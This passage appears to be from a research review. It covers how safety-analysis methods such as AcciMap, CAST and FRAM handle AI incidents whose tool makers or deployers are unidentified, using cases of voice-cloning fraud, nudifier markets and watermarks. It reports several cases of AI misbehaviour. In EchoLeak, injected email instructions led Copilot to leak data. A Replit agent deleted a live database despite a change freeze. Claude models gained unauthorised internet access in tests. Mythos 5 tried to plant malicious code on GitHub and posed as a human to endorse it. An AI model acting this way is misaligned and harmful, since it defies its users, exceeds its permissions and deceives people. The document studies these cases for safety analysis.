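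To call a failure a cause, an analyst has to argue that the harm would probably not have happened without it, as in HPOG's test for an AcciMap arrow. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They classify the primary failure mode as poor reliability. They also note that no human confirmed the detection before the armed response, but they leave this out of their counts because they assign each incident only one failure mode. Yet a human check would probably have prevented the handcuffing as surely as a better detector would. They consider the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the procedure around it.

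A missing party doesn't affect any of these codes, because the researchers didn't record who supplied or deployed the systems. This also limits their recommendations. They propose dividing duties between model developers and the companies that use the models, but acknowledge that this advice comes from the governance literature, not their data.

### Hypotheses and missing fields for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks using tools such as browsers, email accounts and code editors, which gives investigators more places to look for a cause. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into three groups:

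- System factors are the same each time people use the agent. They include its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

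System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. An investigator starts with a report and produces hypotheses, each linked to the evidence that could test it, such as the agent's logs. If the developer is unidentified, the investigator can still form hypotheses, but most of those about system factors will remain untested. Contextual factors may be easier to establish, since the user might still have the prompt and the web page might still be online.

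*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is designed for comparing many events. It describes 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Each record must have a source that the curators retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. The curators set aside 52 leads that didn't meet this standard. The required fields cover how the event began, the agent's role, how independently it acted, the safeguards in place and whether anyone suffered real harm.

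Coders mark a field as missing if the source doesn't support an answer. For example, if a source doesn't mention safeguards, they enter "unknown" rather than recording that there were none. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the project's website, says that every record is coded for whether a safeguard was present and what it did. But the sources don't mention this in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. Requiring a field doesn't add information that was never published, but it gives a rough measure of how much is missing.

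The registry excludes deepfakes, so it wouldn't include a fake investment video. Its developers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of how often the two would have agreed independently.

### EchoLeak under two schemes

In 2025, researchers found a weakness, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question, it could send confidential data to the attacker, even if the user had never clicked anything in it. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

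EchoLeak, the case study Ezell and colleagues use, is also in the registry. The table combines the published classifications with entries that follow from the registry's rules.

| Question | Ezell and colleagues | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| How did it start? | Contextual factor: a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read | Indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent retrieves |
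| What did the agent do wrong? | Cognitive error: it mistook the commands for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway | The agent acted, at the "assistant" level of autonomy |
| Why did nothing stop it? | System factor: the scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output | Safeguard field, if the source supports an entry |
| Was anyone harmed? | No separate category | Demonstrated only, because no customer harm was documented |
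| What is still unknown? | How the scaffolding was designed, and which cognitive error occurred | What access to tools the agent had |

The classifications are compatible but serve different purposes. The registry entry lets a researcher find every case of indirect prompt injection and separate actual losses from demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why Copilot obeyed. Ezell and colleagues offer two possible explanations, each with a different fix. If Copilot couldn't tell the attacker's commands from the user's, its developers need to mark the source of each instruction more clearly. If it recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway, they need to change how it responds to such commands. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right, so Ezell and colleagues list the logs and documents that would.

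Neither classification covers why Microsoft released Copilot with this weakness. The registry has no field for a company's internal decisions. Ezell and colleagues include development choices among their system factors, but their list covers only the product and its training, not budgets, deadlines or regulation.

### Naming a mechanism without a culprit

EchoLeak is good evidence that a classification can describe a mechanism without identifying a culprit. There was no known attacker, and the description would be the same if an unidentified criminal had sent the email. This is possible because the researchers could see the mechanism in the email and Copilot's response. Similarly, invented court cases in a lawyer's filing show that a model hallucinated, even if the lawyer won't say which model.

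A deepfake advertisement reveals less, because nobody can tell from the video alone whether the tool that made it had a consent check. The available label, "malicious use", describes the unidentified person's intent but very little about how the fraud succeeded. A database could contain thousands of incidents with this label without helping anyone choose between better checks on advertisers, consent rules for video tools and delays on bank transfers.

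Some categories indicate who could act, even when nobody knows who did. For example, Jiao and colleagues assign model failures to developers, and misuse to platforms and the controls they place on users. These assignments follow from the category alone, so they aren't evidence that a platform's controls were weak in any particular incident.

### Causes that matter only in combination

Critics object that fixed categories separate causes that produced the harm only in combination. In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

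In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1152* has a machine-assigned category from the MIT taxonomy, "lack of capability or robustness", and no GMF labels. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 failure modes and uses the deletion as an example of "insufficient control", meaning that users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. Both labels are reasonable, but the first is a reason to improve the agent and the second is a reason to give users better controls.

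Neither label covers the fact, reported by Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and the live product. Separate databases might have limited the destruction to test data, although the shared database would have caused no harm that day if the agent had obeyed the freeze. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun separating the databases, a repair that an analyst would not have identified from either category.

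The objection is strongest against schemes that allow only one cause per incident. Ezell and colleagues' framework could record both the agent's error and its excessive access. Li and colleagues coded lawyers' submission of invented cases as both hallucination and improper use, and explained that the harm required both. They had to explain this in prose because two labels don't show whether both causes were needed or either would have been enough. In an AcciMap, the analyst can at least draw an arrow from each cause to the outcome and test each one.

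The Replit record also doesn't name the upstream supplier of the agent's model, though it lists Replit as developer and deployer. Naming the supplier wouldn't change the labels, so they can't help anyone find out whether the model contributed to the agent's disobedience.

Researchers can search for combinations statistically. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examines 13,602 faults from 40 agent systems and looks for fault types, symptoms and root causes that tend to occur together. The strength of such a rule is its confidence:

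confidence(A → B) = number of records with both A and B / number of records with A

If 80 of 100 records with a certain fault also have a certain root cause, the confidence is 80%. When only the fault is visible, an investigator can use confidence to decide what to check first, which could be useful if the developer is out of reach. But confidence measures only co-occurrence, and a high value means little if most records have that root cause anyway. The study's algorithm, Apriori, also discards combinations that occur too rarely, so it could miss an unusual one like a disobedient agent and a shared database.

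## Representing a party that is unidentified or hostile

A coder can label a fraud "malicious use" without knowing who was involved, but an AcciMap analyst needs to know this early in the process. In Wong and Pawlicki's ten-step version of the method, the analyst draws the Actor Map in step four, before mapping the events or listing any contributing factors, so if nobody knows who made the tool used in the fraud, the Actor Map has a gap before that later work begins.

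Nobody seems to have published a way of dealing with this gap. Six searches of academic databases and the wider web found no AcciMap or CAST study of an AI incident with unidentified upstream parties. Mylius recommends CAST for investigating serious AI incidents, and points out that a company with an existing STPA could start quickly by reusing its control structure. But the past investigations in that paper concern NASA, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. The nearest work on AI is the framework by Ezell and colleagues, which depends largely on records that developers and deployers hold. Kroll and colleagues still list it as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems.

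### Roles, grades and rival versions

The procedure below builds on two existing practices. The diagrams by Rasmussen and Stanton use generic entries, such as "Uber engineers", and an analyst can ask what a role contributed as easily as what a company did. CAST analysts write down the questions they can't answer. Only the first step of the procedure is established, and the rest is an untested proposal.

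1. Enter the role instead of the name.
2. State why somebody must have filled that role.
3. Grade each factor, and each arrow, as documented, inferred or conjectured.
4. Draw a rival version of the diagram for each kind of party that could have filled the role.
5. Keep only the recommendations that would help in every version.

A role is a position in the events, such as "maker of the voice-cloning tool". One person, one firm or several may have held it, and the same party may also have held another role. The role stays on the diagram even if nobody ever identifies who held it. By contrast, on the incident report form in Sidhu and colleagues, reporters give details of each system "known to the reporter", so a tool they can't identify might not appear.

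The second step stops analysts from inventing parties. If software generated a voice, somebody must have made the software and somebody must have run it. But a separate company may not have supplied the underlying model, because the tool maker could have trained its own. The analyst should leave a role like this off the diagram or mark it as conjecture.

The three grades could work as follows:

- A factor is documented if a source in a position to know reports it, or if the analyst can observe it directly.
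- A factor is inferred if it follows from documented facts and a general premise that the analyst states.
- A factor is conjectured if it fits the facts but at least one competing explanation fits them too.

Grading has precedents, such as Pittaras and McGregor's labels "known" and "potential". Sidhu and colleagues' form also includes "suspected contributing factors" and a box for "unknown", but "suspected" could mean anything from a hunch to near certainty.

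Each arrow needs its own grade because two documented factors may be unrelated. Doubt also accumulates along a chain. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of three arrows, and the doubts are independent, the probability that the whole chain is right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A long chain of inferred arrows from a regulator to a victim may therefore be little more likely to be right than wrong, even though each arrow looks reasonable.

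The number of rival diagrams grows quickly with the number of unidentified roles. Three roles with two candidates each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 diagrams. Most of these will lead to the same recommendations, so an analyst can merge those that do and add a new diagram only if it would change the recommendations.

### A cloned voice and two possible tool makers

Suppose a man gets a phone call from someone who sounds like his daughter. The caller says she has had a car accident and needs £8,000 for a lawyer. He transfers the money and learns an hour later that his daughter has been at work all day. His phone recorded the call. An audio expert concludes that software generated the voice and that it closely matches the daughter's, but nobody identifies the caller or the software.

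The caller might have used a commercial website that clones a voice from an uploaded recording, or downloaded an open model and run it at home. The table shows how some of the factors would look in each case.

| Factor | Grade | Commercial service | Open model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sent £8,000 to a new payee without delay | Documented, from bank records | Same | Same |
| The caller had a recording of the daughter | Inferred | The service received a copy | The recording may never have left the caller's computer |
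| Nothing stopped the caller from cloning her voice without her consent | Inferred | The service had no check, or the caller got around it | Nobody else was in a position to check |
| The tool maker left out a consent check to save money | Conjectured | Possible | Possible, but a user could probably have removed the check anyway |

The second row depends on the expert's comparison of the two voices. Without it, we could not rule out that the caller used an invented young woman's voice and relied on a frightened father to mistake it for his daughter's. The recording of her voice would then be conjecture, and so would the basis for any advice about keeping one's voice off the internet.

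The analyst then tests each recommendation by asking whether it would probably have prevented the loss.

| Recommendation | Commercial service | Open model at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks delay large first payments to a new payee and phone the customer | Would probably help | Would probably help | Keep |
| Families agree on a password for emergencies | Would probably help | Would probably help | Keep |
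| Services make the speaker read out a random sentence before cloning a voice | Would probably help | No effect | Set aside |
| Suppliers stop releasing the weights of voice-cloning models | No effect | Might help, if no other model was available | Set aside |

A recommendation that has been set aside may still be a good one. Having the speaker read out a random sentence could prevent many frauds if most callers use commercial services, but this one call is not enough to establish whether they do.

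Some recommendations fit both versions only because they are vague. "Tool makers should prevent unauthorised cloning" means checking uploads in one version and deciding whether to release weights in the other. The analyst should therefore specify who would do what before testing a recommendation.

A third version might be that the maker sells the tool specifically to fraudsters. Such a maker would never voluntarily adopt a consent check, which is another reason to set that recommendation aside. The advice to banks and families would not change. Rival versions should therefore differ in what the unidentified party wanted as well as in what kind of product it made.

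The fifth step has a more serious drawback. The bank is the same in every version, so advice to the bank nearly always holds, but advice to tool makers has to suit every possible maker. An analyst who studied fifty such calls one at a time might never recommend anything to a tool maker, even if commercial services had produced most of the voices. Publishing the recommendations that were set aside, with the version each depends on, would help others reconsider them when more tools have been identified.

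### FRAM: functions instead of parties

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), one of the eight methods that Stanton applied to the Uber crash, might seem to avoid the problem. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, set it out in a 2012 book. It belongs to resilience engineering, a school of safety research whose members study how people's performance ordinarily varies instead of classifying actions as correct or mistaken. A FRAM diagram is made up of functions, which are things that somebody or something does, such as "clone a voice" or "approve a payment". Each function has six aspects, and the table shows them for the cloning of the daughter's voice.

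| Aspect | Meaning | "Clone a voice" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A recording of the daughter and a script |
| Output | The result | Speech in her voice |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | An open account or an installed program |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A model and computing power |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | Consent checks, terms of use |
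| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | Before the call, and fast enough if the conversation is live |

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another. For example, the cloned speech is a resource for "persuade the father", whose output, a payment request, is the input to "approve the payment". After listing the functions, the analyst describes how each output can vary, perhaps by being late or imprecise, and looks for variations that reinforce each other, an effect Hollnagel calls resonance. In the example, a poor phone line hides flaws in the voice, a worried parent acts faster than usual, and the bank's staff are rushing through a busy afternoon. Each of these conditions is ordinary and might have done no harm alone.

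FRAM makes it easier to start the analysis without names. The analyst can put "Clone a voice" on the diagram without knowing who made the tool, and one diagram can cover both the commercial service and the open model until the analyst reaches the control aspect. The two versions differ there because a company can set conditions on the use of its own website but has little control over a program on someone else's computer. The analyst still doesn't know what the controls were. With FRAM, the missing information is one aspect of a function rather than the name of a party, which is more precise but no easier to find out.

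To describe how a function varies in FRAM, an analyst also needs to know something about how it normally performs, and can't observe this for an unidentified tool. Somebody has to carry out the recommendations, so the analyst has to add the parties back at the end. FRAM also did poorly in Stanton's comparison of methods. It is probably most useful as a first sketch, before the analyst draws an Actor Map.

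The voice-cloning function also worked well for the caller. The harm occurred because the caller's part of the system succeeded, which is a problem for all these methods.

### Accident models and people who want the harm

Neither Rasmussen's account of gradual drift nor Leveson's assumption that people mean no harm fits a fraudster. A CAST analyst who asks why the call seemed like a good idea to the caller learns little, and any recommendation addressed to the caller is useless. One could conclude that fraud belongs to criminology and that accident models don't apply.

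Safety researchers have responded by applying the models to everyone except the attacker. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for computer security. The method shifts attention from the threat to the wider structure that let the system enter the vulnerable state that the threat exploits. The early steps are much the same as in ordinary STPA. The main difference comes at the end, when analysts look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each insecure control action.

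This works because a controller can make the same mistake whether the cause is innocent or malicious. A bank employee may release a payment because a computer fault hid a warning or because a fraudster had coached the customer to lie. In both cases the employee has a false belief about the payment that a second source of information could correct. STAMP's definition of a hazard also allows for an attacker, because a fraudster can be one of the outside conditions that turn a hazardous state into a loss.

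Salim and Madnick (2016), in *Cyber Safety*, used CAST on the theft of payment card data from the American retailer TJX, which affected about 46 million customers. The hackers got in through a wrongly configured Wi-Fi access point at a store in Miami. They appear in the chain of events, and the version of CAST that Salim and Madnick follow has analysts look for "unhandled external disturbances". Most of the analysis, however, concerns parties that could have limited the damage:

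- TJX had put off replacing weak encryption to save money.
- The bank that processed its card payments was supposed to make TJX follow the card industry's security standard, but TJX was also its customer and could have moved to another bank.
- Massachusetts, where TJX had its headquarters, didn't require retailers to follow the standard, whereas Nevada did.

The police knew that Albert Gonzalez led the hackers, but none of these findings depends on knowing that. Salim and Madnick also compared their recommendations with those of the US and Canadian authorities. They made several that the authorities did not. Their analysis did not explicitly produce two Canadian recommendations, on encryption and monitoring, but they argue that their broader recommendations cover both. The comparison favours their method, though they carried it out themselves.

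The Equifax breach of 2017 is a closer test, because the attackers' identity was unknown for years. Intruders took personal data on about 148 million people from the credit reporting company. In February 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military (Setzer, 2020, *U.S. Indicts Four Chinese Military Hackers in Equifax Breach*). Seven months later, Kabanov and Madnick (2020) published an analysis inspired by CAST, *A Systematic Study of the Control Failures in the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*. They call the intruders just "the attackers" in their account of the seven hazards.

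Kabanov and Madnick drew 19 control loops across four levels, from network monitoring up to federal and state regulators. In one loop, a security certificate had expired in November 2016, so the monitoring equipment let encrypted traffic through uninspected, and nobody noticed for about nine months. In another, the security team emailed a warning about a software flaw to more than 400 people, but not to the person operating the vulnerable system. These failures would have helped a criminal gang as much as an army unit.

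The study also shows how analysts can support an arrow without the attacker's cooperation. Kabanov and Madnick argue that a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, would have helped stop the attack, and they note that Equifax's two main competitors had such firewalls configured to block attacks on this flaw. They also built a test system with the same flaw and found that two scanning tools missed it unless given the exact location to scan. They say where their evidence is weaker. They only hypothesise that the attackers found the vulnerable system through public sources, and they call their diagram of Equifax's monitoring equipment the "most likely" one. This resembles the grading of factors proposed above, but without a fixed scale.

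But their evidence about Equifax was exceptionally good, because federal and state investigators had collected and reviewed more than 45,000 pages of documents. The study is strong evidence that analysts can analyse an attack without knowing the attacker if they know the victim organisation very well. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so when the bank's and platform's records are also unavailable, as they often are in AI fraud. The support also comes entirely from the STAMP family of methods. A single search for AcciMap studies of crime or terrorism found none.

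### The parts of a fraud that a disturbance hides

Treating the attacker as a disturbance can also remove the tool maker from the analysis. Kabanov and Madnick used a standard seven-phase description of a cyberattack and identified hazards in every phase except "weaponization", when somebody prepares the malicious software. They excluded that phase because it often happens outside the victim's system. Yet a program for exploiting the flaw had been public on the code-sharing site GitHub since 11 March 2017, two months before the attack began. Their analysis does not cover why somebody published it or whether GitHub should have hosted it.

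That boundary makes sense for a study meant to help companies defend themselves, and it fits Dobbe's advice on where to draw one. In an AI fraud, however, one of the main things to explain is how the tool came to be made, so the analyst has to put the tool maker back inside the boundary as a controller with choices, while leaving the fraudster outside. This is awkward if the same people made the tool and committed the fraud, which is another reason to draw rival versions.

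Attackers also differ from most disturbances, such as snow on a road, in that they adapt to controls. A fraudster who meets a payment delay will look for a way around it. A recommendation that would have prevented one call may therefore only lead the fraudster to change the script for the next.

A red team, a group that takes the attacker's side and looks for ways in, can help with this. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) combine red teaming with STPA-Sec for systems containing AI, where attackers have extra options such as malicious prompts and poisoned training data. A red team could do the same for the phone fraud. If its members knew that the bank now delays large payments and phones the customer, they might instruct the father to tell the bank that he is buying a used car. The analyst would then have to revise the first recommendation, for example by having the bank ask whether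 anyone had told the customer what to say. The recommendation had worked with both versions of the tool maker, but in each the caller behaved exactly as before.

Drawing a fraud operation as a disturbance also hides its inner structure. Many such operations have managers, suppliers and workers, and some of the workers are coerced or trafficked and may not want to harm anyone. The police and labour authorities could act on the operation, but they have no obvious place on a diagram that starts with the phone call. Explaining the operation would require a second control structure, with its managers as controllers and the calls as the process they control. Without evidence from the police or former workers, most of that structure would be conjecture.

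## Evidence that can reveal an upstream party

An analyst can change a factor's grade from conjectured to documented only with evidence about the particular tool, account or company. This evidence may be in the fake image or recording, or in the records of firms that did business with the tool maker. When neither source is available, studies of the wider market can at least suggest what kinds of party to look for.

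### Two studies of who supplies the tools

The most detailed research on suppliers of deepfake tools concerns fake intimate images, not fraud. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped 11 categories of technology that help people make and spread such images without the subject's consent:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, generative models, and the apps and websites that give people access to the models |
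| Distribution | Channels such as social media and dedicated websites |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Platforms for sharing code and models, and providers of hosting, domain names and sign-in |
| Payment | Card companies, payment apps, cryptocurrencies |

The map draws on more than a hundred sources, including research papers, journalism, lawsuits and platforms' rules, and focuses on technologies whose role several sources documented. It is therefore reliable as a list of roles, though it could leave out a supplier that no journalist has noticed. An analyst could use it as a ready-made Actor Map and add the names later.

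Little is known about which models are used by "nudifiers", apps and websites that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Nudifiers advertise that they use generative AI but don't specify the model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that links nudifiers to the models they use. An investigator who has identified the tool maker may therefore still not know who supplied the model.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied the people who pass on tools and instructions. They collected 282,154 comments from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 78,308 posts and comments from six sections of Reddit, covering 165 days up to 21 November 2025. For 4chan, they labelled the poster's role and activity in 400 posts by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. For Reddit, they searched for the names of 54 commercial nudifiers.

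Guides on 4chan led to 156 LoRA add-ons, which imitated 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudifier, and two-thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits when someone signed up.

"Educators", who answer technical questions and share guides, wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan posts. But of 71 named users who started posting fake images during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with an educator. This doesn't establish that educators led them to start, because there is no matching figure for users who never started. These named users are also unusual, since more than 95% of posts had no lasting username attached.

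The labels also contain errors. Medeiros and colleagues tested the classifier on 200 other posts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. The classifier scored 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for activities. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true counts are probably higher.

### From a market to one incident

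Suppose somebody uses an unidentified nudifier website on a photograph of a colleague. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such websites by The Indicator, a publication about online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them (73%), and 53 (62%) let users sign in with a Google account. These figures are good reasons to ask those companies first, but they don't show that any of them served this particular website. If the investigator has the web address, a technical lookup of the site is better evidence. Without the address, the investigator has only the percentages, and the companies have no site to look up.

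Forum data are even harder to apply to one case. On 4chan, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%, but the figures come from a single board, and a mention could be a question or a complaint. Attributing any given image to Stable Diffusion on this basis would still be conjecture.

Market studies are more useful for recommendations, and can give an analyst reason to revisit some that were set aside because they wouldn't suit every possible tool maker. For example, more than half of the websites in The Indicator's audit would have to change how users log in if Google stopped providing sign-in for nudifiers, whether or not this would have prevented the incident being studied.

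These figures can soon become outdated. In spring 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of tools on 4chan in July and August and suggest that the ban may have moved activity there. Their data start in June, after the ban, so they cannot compare this rise with the level of mentions before the ban.

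The closure of Mr.DeepFakes, a website with more than 650,000 users, shows that a supplier can be important and still unidentified. In May 2025, the site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Ding and colleagues could place this provider on their map without knowing its name.

### The walker image and Google's watermark

On 11 December 2025, the X account of Keith Edwards, a Democratic strategist, posted an image that seemed to show President Trump using a walker. The image received millions of views, according to WCVB's *Real or deepfake?* (2025). For *Fact Check*, an article on the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Duke (2025) used Google's Gemini chatbot to look for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into the output of its AI tools. According to Gemini's output, the watermark was present and most or all of the image was "edited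 or generated with Google AI".

This is good evidence that somebody used a Google tool. It doesn't establish which tool, whether the user started from a real photograph, or who the user was. Duke's headline that Gemini made the image goes slightly further than the result supports.

The AI Incident Database's *Reported Viral AI-Generated Photo Purportedly Shows Donald Trump Using a Walker* reflects most of this uncertainty. The entry lists Google as the developer and both Edwards and "Unknown actors" as deployers. The editors note that it is unknown whether Edwards created the image he posted. Less helpfully, the list of implicated systems includes SynthID, which helped expose the fake, but omits the tool that produced it.

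A watermark is much stronger evidence of who made the tool than an image's appearance, and it can be more informative than extensive press coverage. In June 2025, somebody used a cloned voice to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least five senior officials. The AI Incident Database has 23 reports on that incident, compared with three on the walker image. But its developer labels for the Rubio incident include classes such as "Deepfake technology developers", and the deployers are still unknown.

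Visible features can also point to a tool. The same database lists Synthesia, which sells ready-made AI presenters, as the developer in an incident involving a video that supported Burkina Faso's military ruler. The video reportedly used Synthesia's avatars. As with the walker image, the database names the tool maker but identifies the people who used the tool only as a group, the "Pro-Ibrahim Traoré information ecosystem".

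### When a watermark is missing or misleading

A watermark can reveal a company only if the company uses one. If Google's detector finds no watermark in an image, the image may have come from another company's tool or from an open model on somebody's own computer, or it may have come from a Google tool and lost its watermark in editing.

How much a negative result means depends on how often watermarks survive. Suppose that 30% of the fakes an investigator receives come from Google's tools, and that the watermark is still readable in 90% of those. If the detector never reports a watermark by mistake, the probability that an unmarked fake came from Google is:

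(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If only half of the watermarks survived, the probability would be about 18%. In either case, the investigator would have a reason to look for another tool but would learn nothing about which one.

Outsiders also depend on the company to read the mark. PolitiFact (2026) reported SynthID in another fake image of Trump and describes it as invisible to humans but detectable by Google's technology, so a fact-checker must trust Google's answer. Duke received that answer from a chatbot, which added that the result agreed with "visual evidence and fact-checks". An analyst should record only the detector's result, because fact-checkers who repeat one another don't provide independent confirmation.

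The phrase "edited or generated" also means that a genuine photograph might carry the watermark if someone brightened it with a Google tool. A person embarrassed by the photograph could then cite the watermark as proof that it is fake.

A watermark may also reveal the model supplier without revealing the tool maker. If a small face-swapping app sends its users' photographs to a large company's model, the output could carry that company's watermark. The company would then have to check its customer records to identify the app.

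Provenance data, an alternative to watermarks, are signed information that a camera or program attaches to a file. They may record the tool, the date and later edits. They can be much more detailed than a watermark, but they are easier to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without them, and many people see only a copy of a copy of a viral image. Fraudsters can also remove the data deliberately. Even intact data may identify a program but not its user.

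### Records held by other firms

A tool maker that sells to the public and a fraud operation that advertises both need customers, servers and a way to receive money, and each of these creates records at other firms.

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising account | Who paid to promote a tool or a fake investment | The platform | The advertiser used a stolen identity or a hacked account |
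| Payments | Who received a customer's subscription or a victim's savings | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | The money went through hired account holders or private wallets |
| App-store account | Who published an app and collects its revenue | Apple or Google | The publisher is a front company |
| Hosting and sign-in | Who set up a website and who logged in to it | Cloud, domain and sign-in providers | The owner gave false details or the provider is beyond the investigator's legal reach |
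| Generation log | Who uploaded a photograph and what they requested | The tool maker or model supplier | The company deleted the log, or the model ran on the user's own computer |

For commercial nudifiers, such records must be extensive. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, which found 55 apps that could digitally undress women in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had made $117 million. Apple and Google take part of that revenue, so they must have paid somebody the rest. Journalists have also documented thousands of advertisements for nudifiers on Instagram. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to card and payment companies, whose logos appeared on some sellers' web pages.

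Hobbyists leave fewer traces of this sort. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users mostly wanted tools they could run themselves, and that 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudifiers were negative. Users shared files through torrents and temporary file-sharing services, and some moved to Session, an encrypted messaging app that requires no identifying information. 4chan logs users' IP addresses, but users can hide them. Many of the guides had disappeared before the researchers submitted their paper.

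Referral links are a small exception to this anonymity. The app's operator has to know which account a link belongs to in order to give that user credits for recruiting someone. Only about 1% of the codes on Reddit appeared under more than one username, so a code could help an investigator connect posts on different forums. To match a code to an account, the investigator would still need the operator's cooperation or a court order.

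Identifying the maker of a tool used in a fraud usually takes several requests in sequence. A platform's advertising records might lead to a payment card, the card statement might show a subscription to a video tool, and the company that processed the subscription might identify the tool's owner. The investigator may need a separate legal order for each request, possibly in a different country, and cannot continue if any of the records are false or missing.

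Tracing the victim's payment can help identify whoever collected the money, but it reveals nothing about the software unless investigators reach the fraudsters and examine their accounts. Police who recover the money and close the case may therefore never look for the tool maker.

Several companies can hold relevant records even when the deployer is unidentified. In one incident, criminals allegedly used Lovable, an AI tool for building websites, to create and host pages that stole passwords. The AI Incident Database lists Lovable as the developer, "Cybercriminals" as the deployers, and services such as Firebase, Twilio and Telegram among the implicated systems. Database editors can't demand customer records from those companies, but police can use the list to identify which companies to ask for them.

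### What an AI agent's logs contain

Ezell and colleagues, whose framework links each possible cause of an agent incident to the evidence that could test it, set out what investigators need:

- Activity logs contain the user's instructions, the web pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times of each.
- System documentation covers the exact version of the model, its settings, how the developer trained it and what had recently changed.
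- Tool information covers what the agent could use, such as a browser or bank account, along with its permissions and any errors.

Companies would not be expected to publish all of this evidence. An initial incident report would include the model version and a redacted log, and companies would keep the complete records in case an investigator asked for them. For serious incidents, investigators might also need access to the model and its surrounding code to rerun the events.

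The records are often split between several parties. The developer knows how it trained the model, the deployer may have written the system prompt, and the user knows which accounts the agent could open. Even a complete log of one browser session may not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. The agent's written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

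Short retention periods are a bigger problem for victims who don't know whose agent was involved. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A victim who takes six weeks to identify the right company may find that the records have already been deleted.

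A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets staff find the relevant log. Someone who receives a scam email or malicious code has no such ID, so they depend on the company being able to search its logs for the text itself. Logs are therefore more useful for explaining what a known agent did than for identifying an unknown one.

A developer can also search its own logs for incidents that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a later Anthropic assessment covers four. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

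Anthropic's staff scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. No outsider could have run this search, but its results depend on which transcripts Anthropic chose and how well its own model reviewed them.

### An attack whose source the target couldn't see

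The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models before and after release. In July 2026, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with real internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

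In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, opened an account and submitted the code as a proposed improvement. It also created a second account and posed as another human to endorse the proposal, according to the passage of AISI's technical report that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog.

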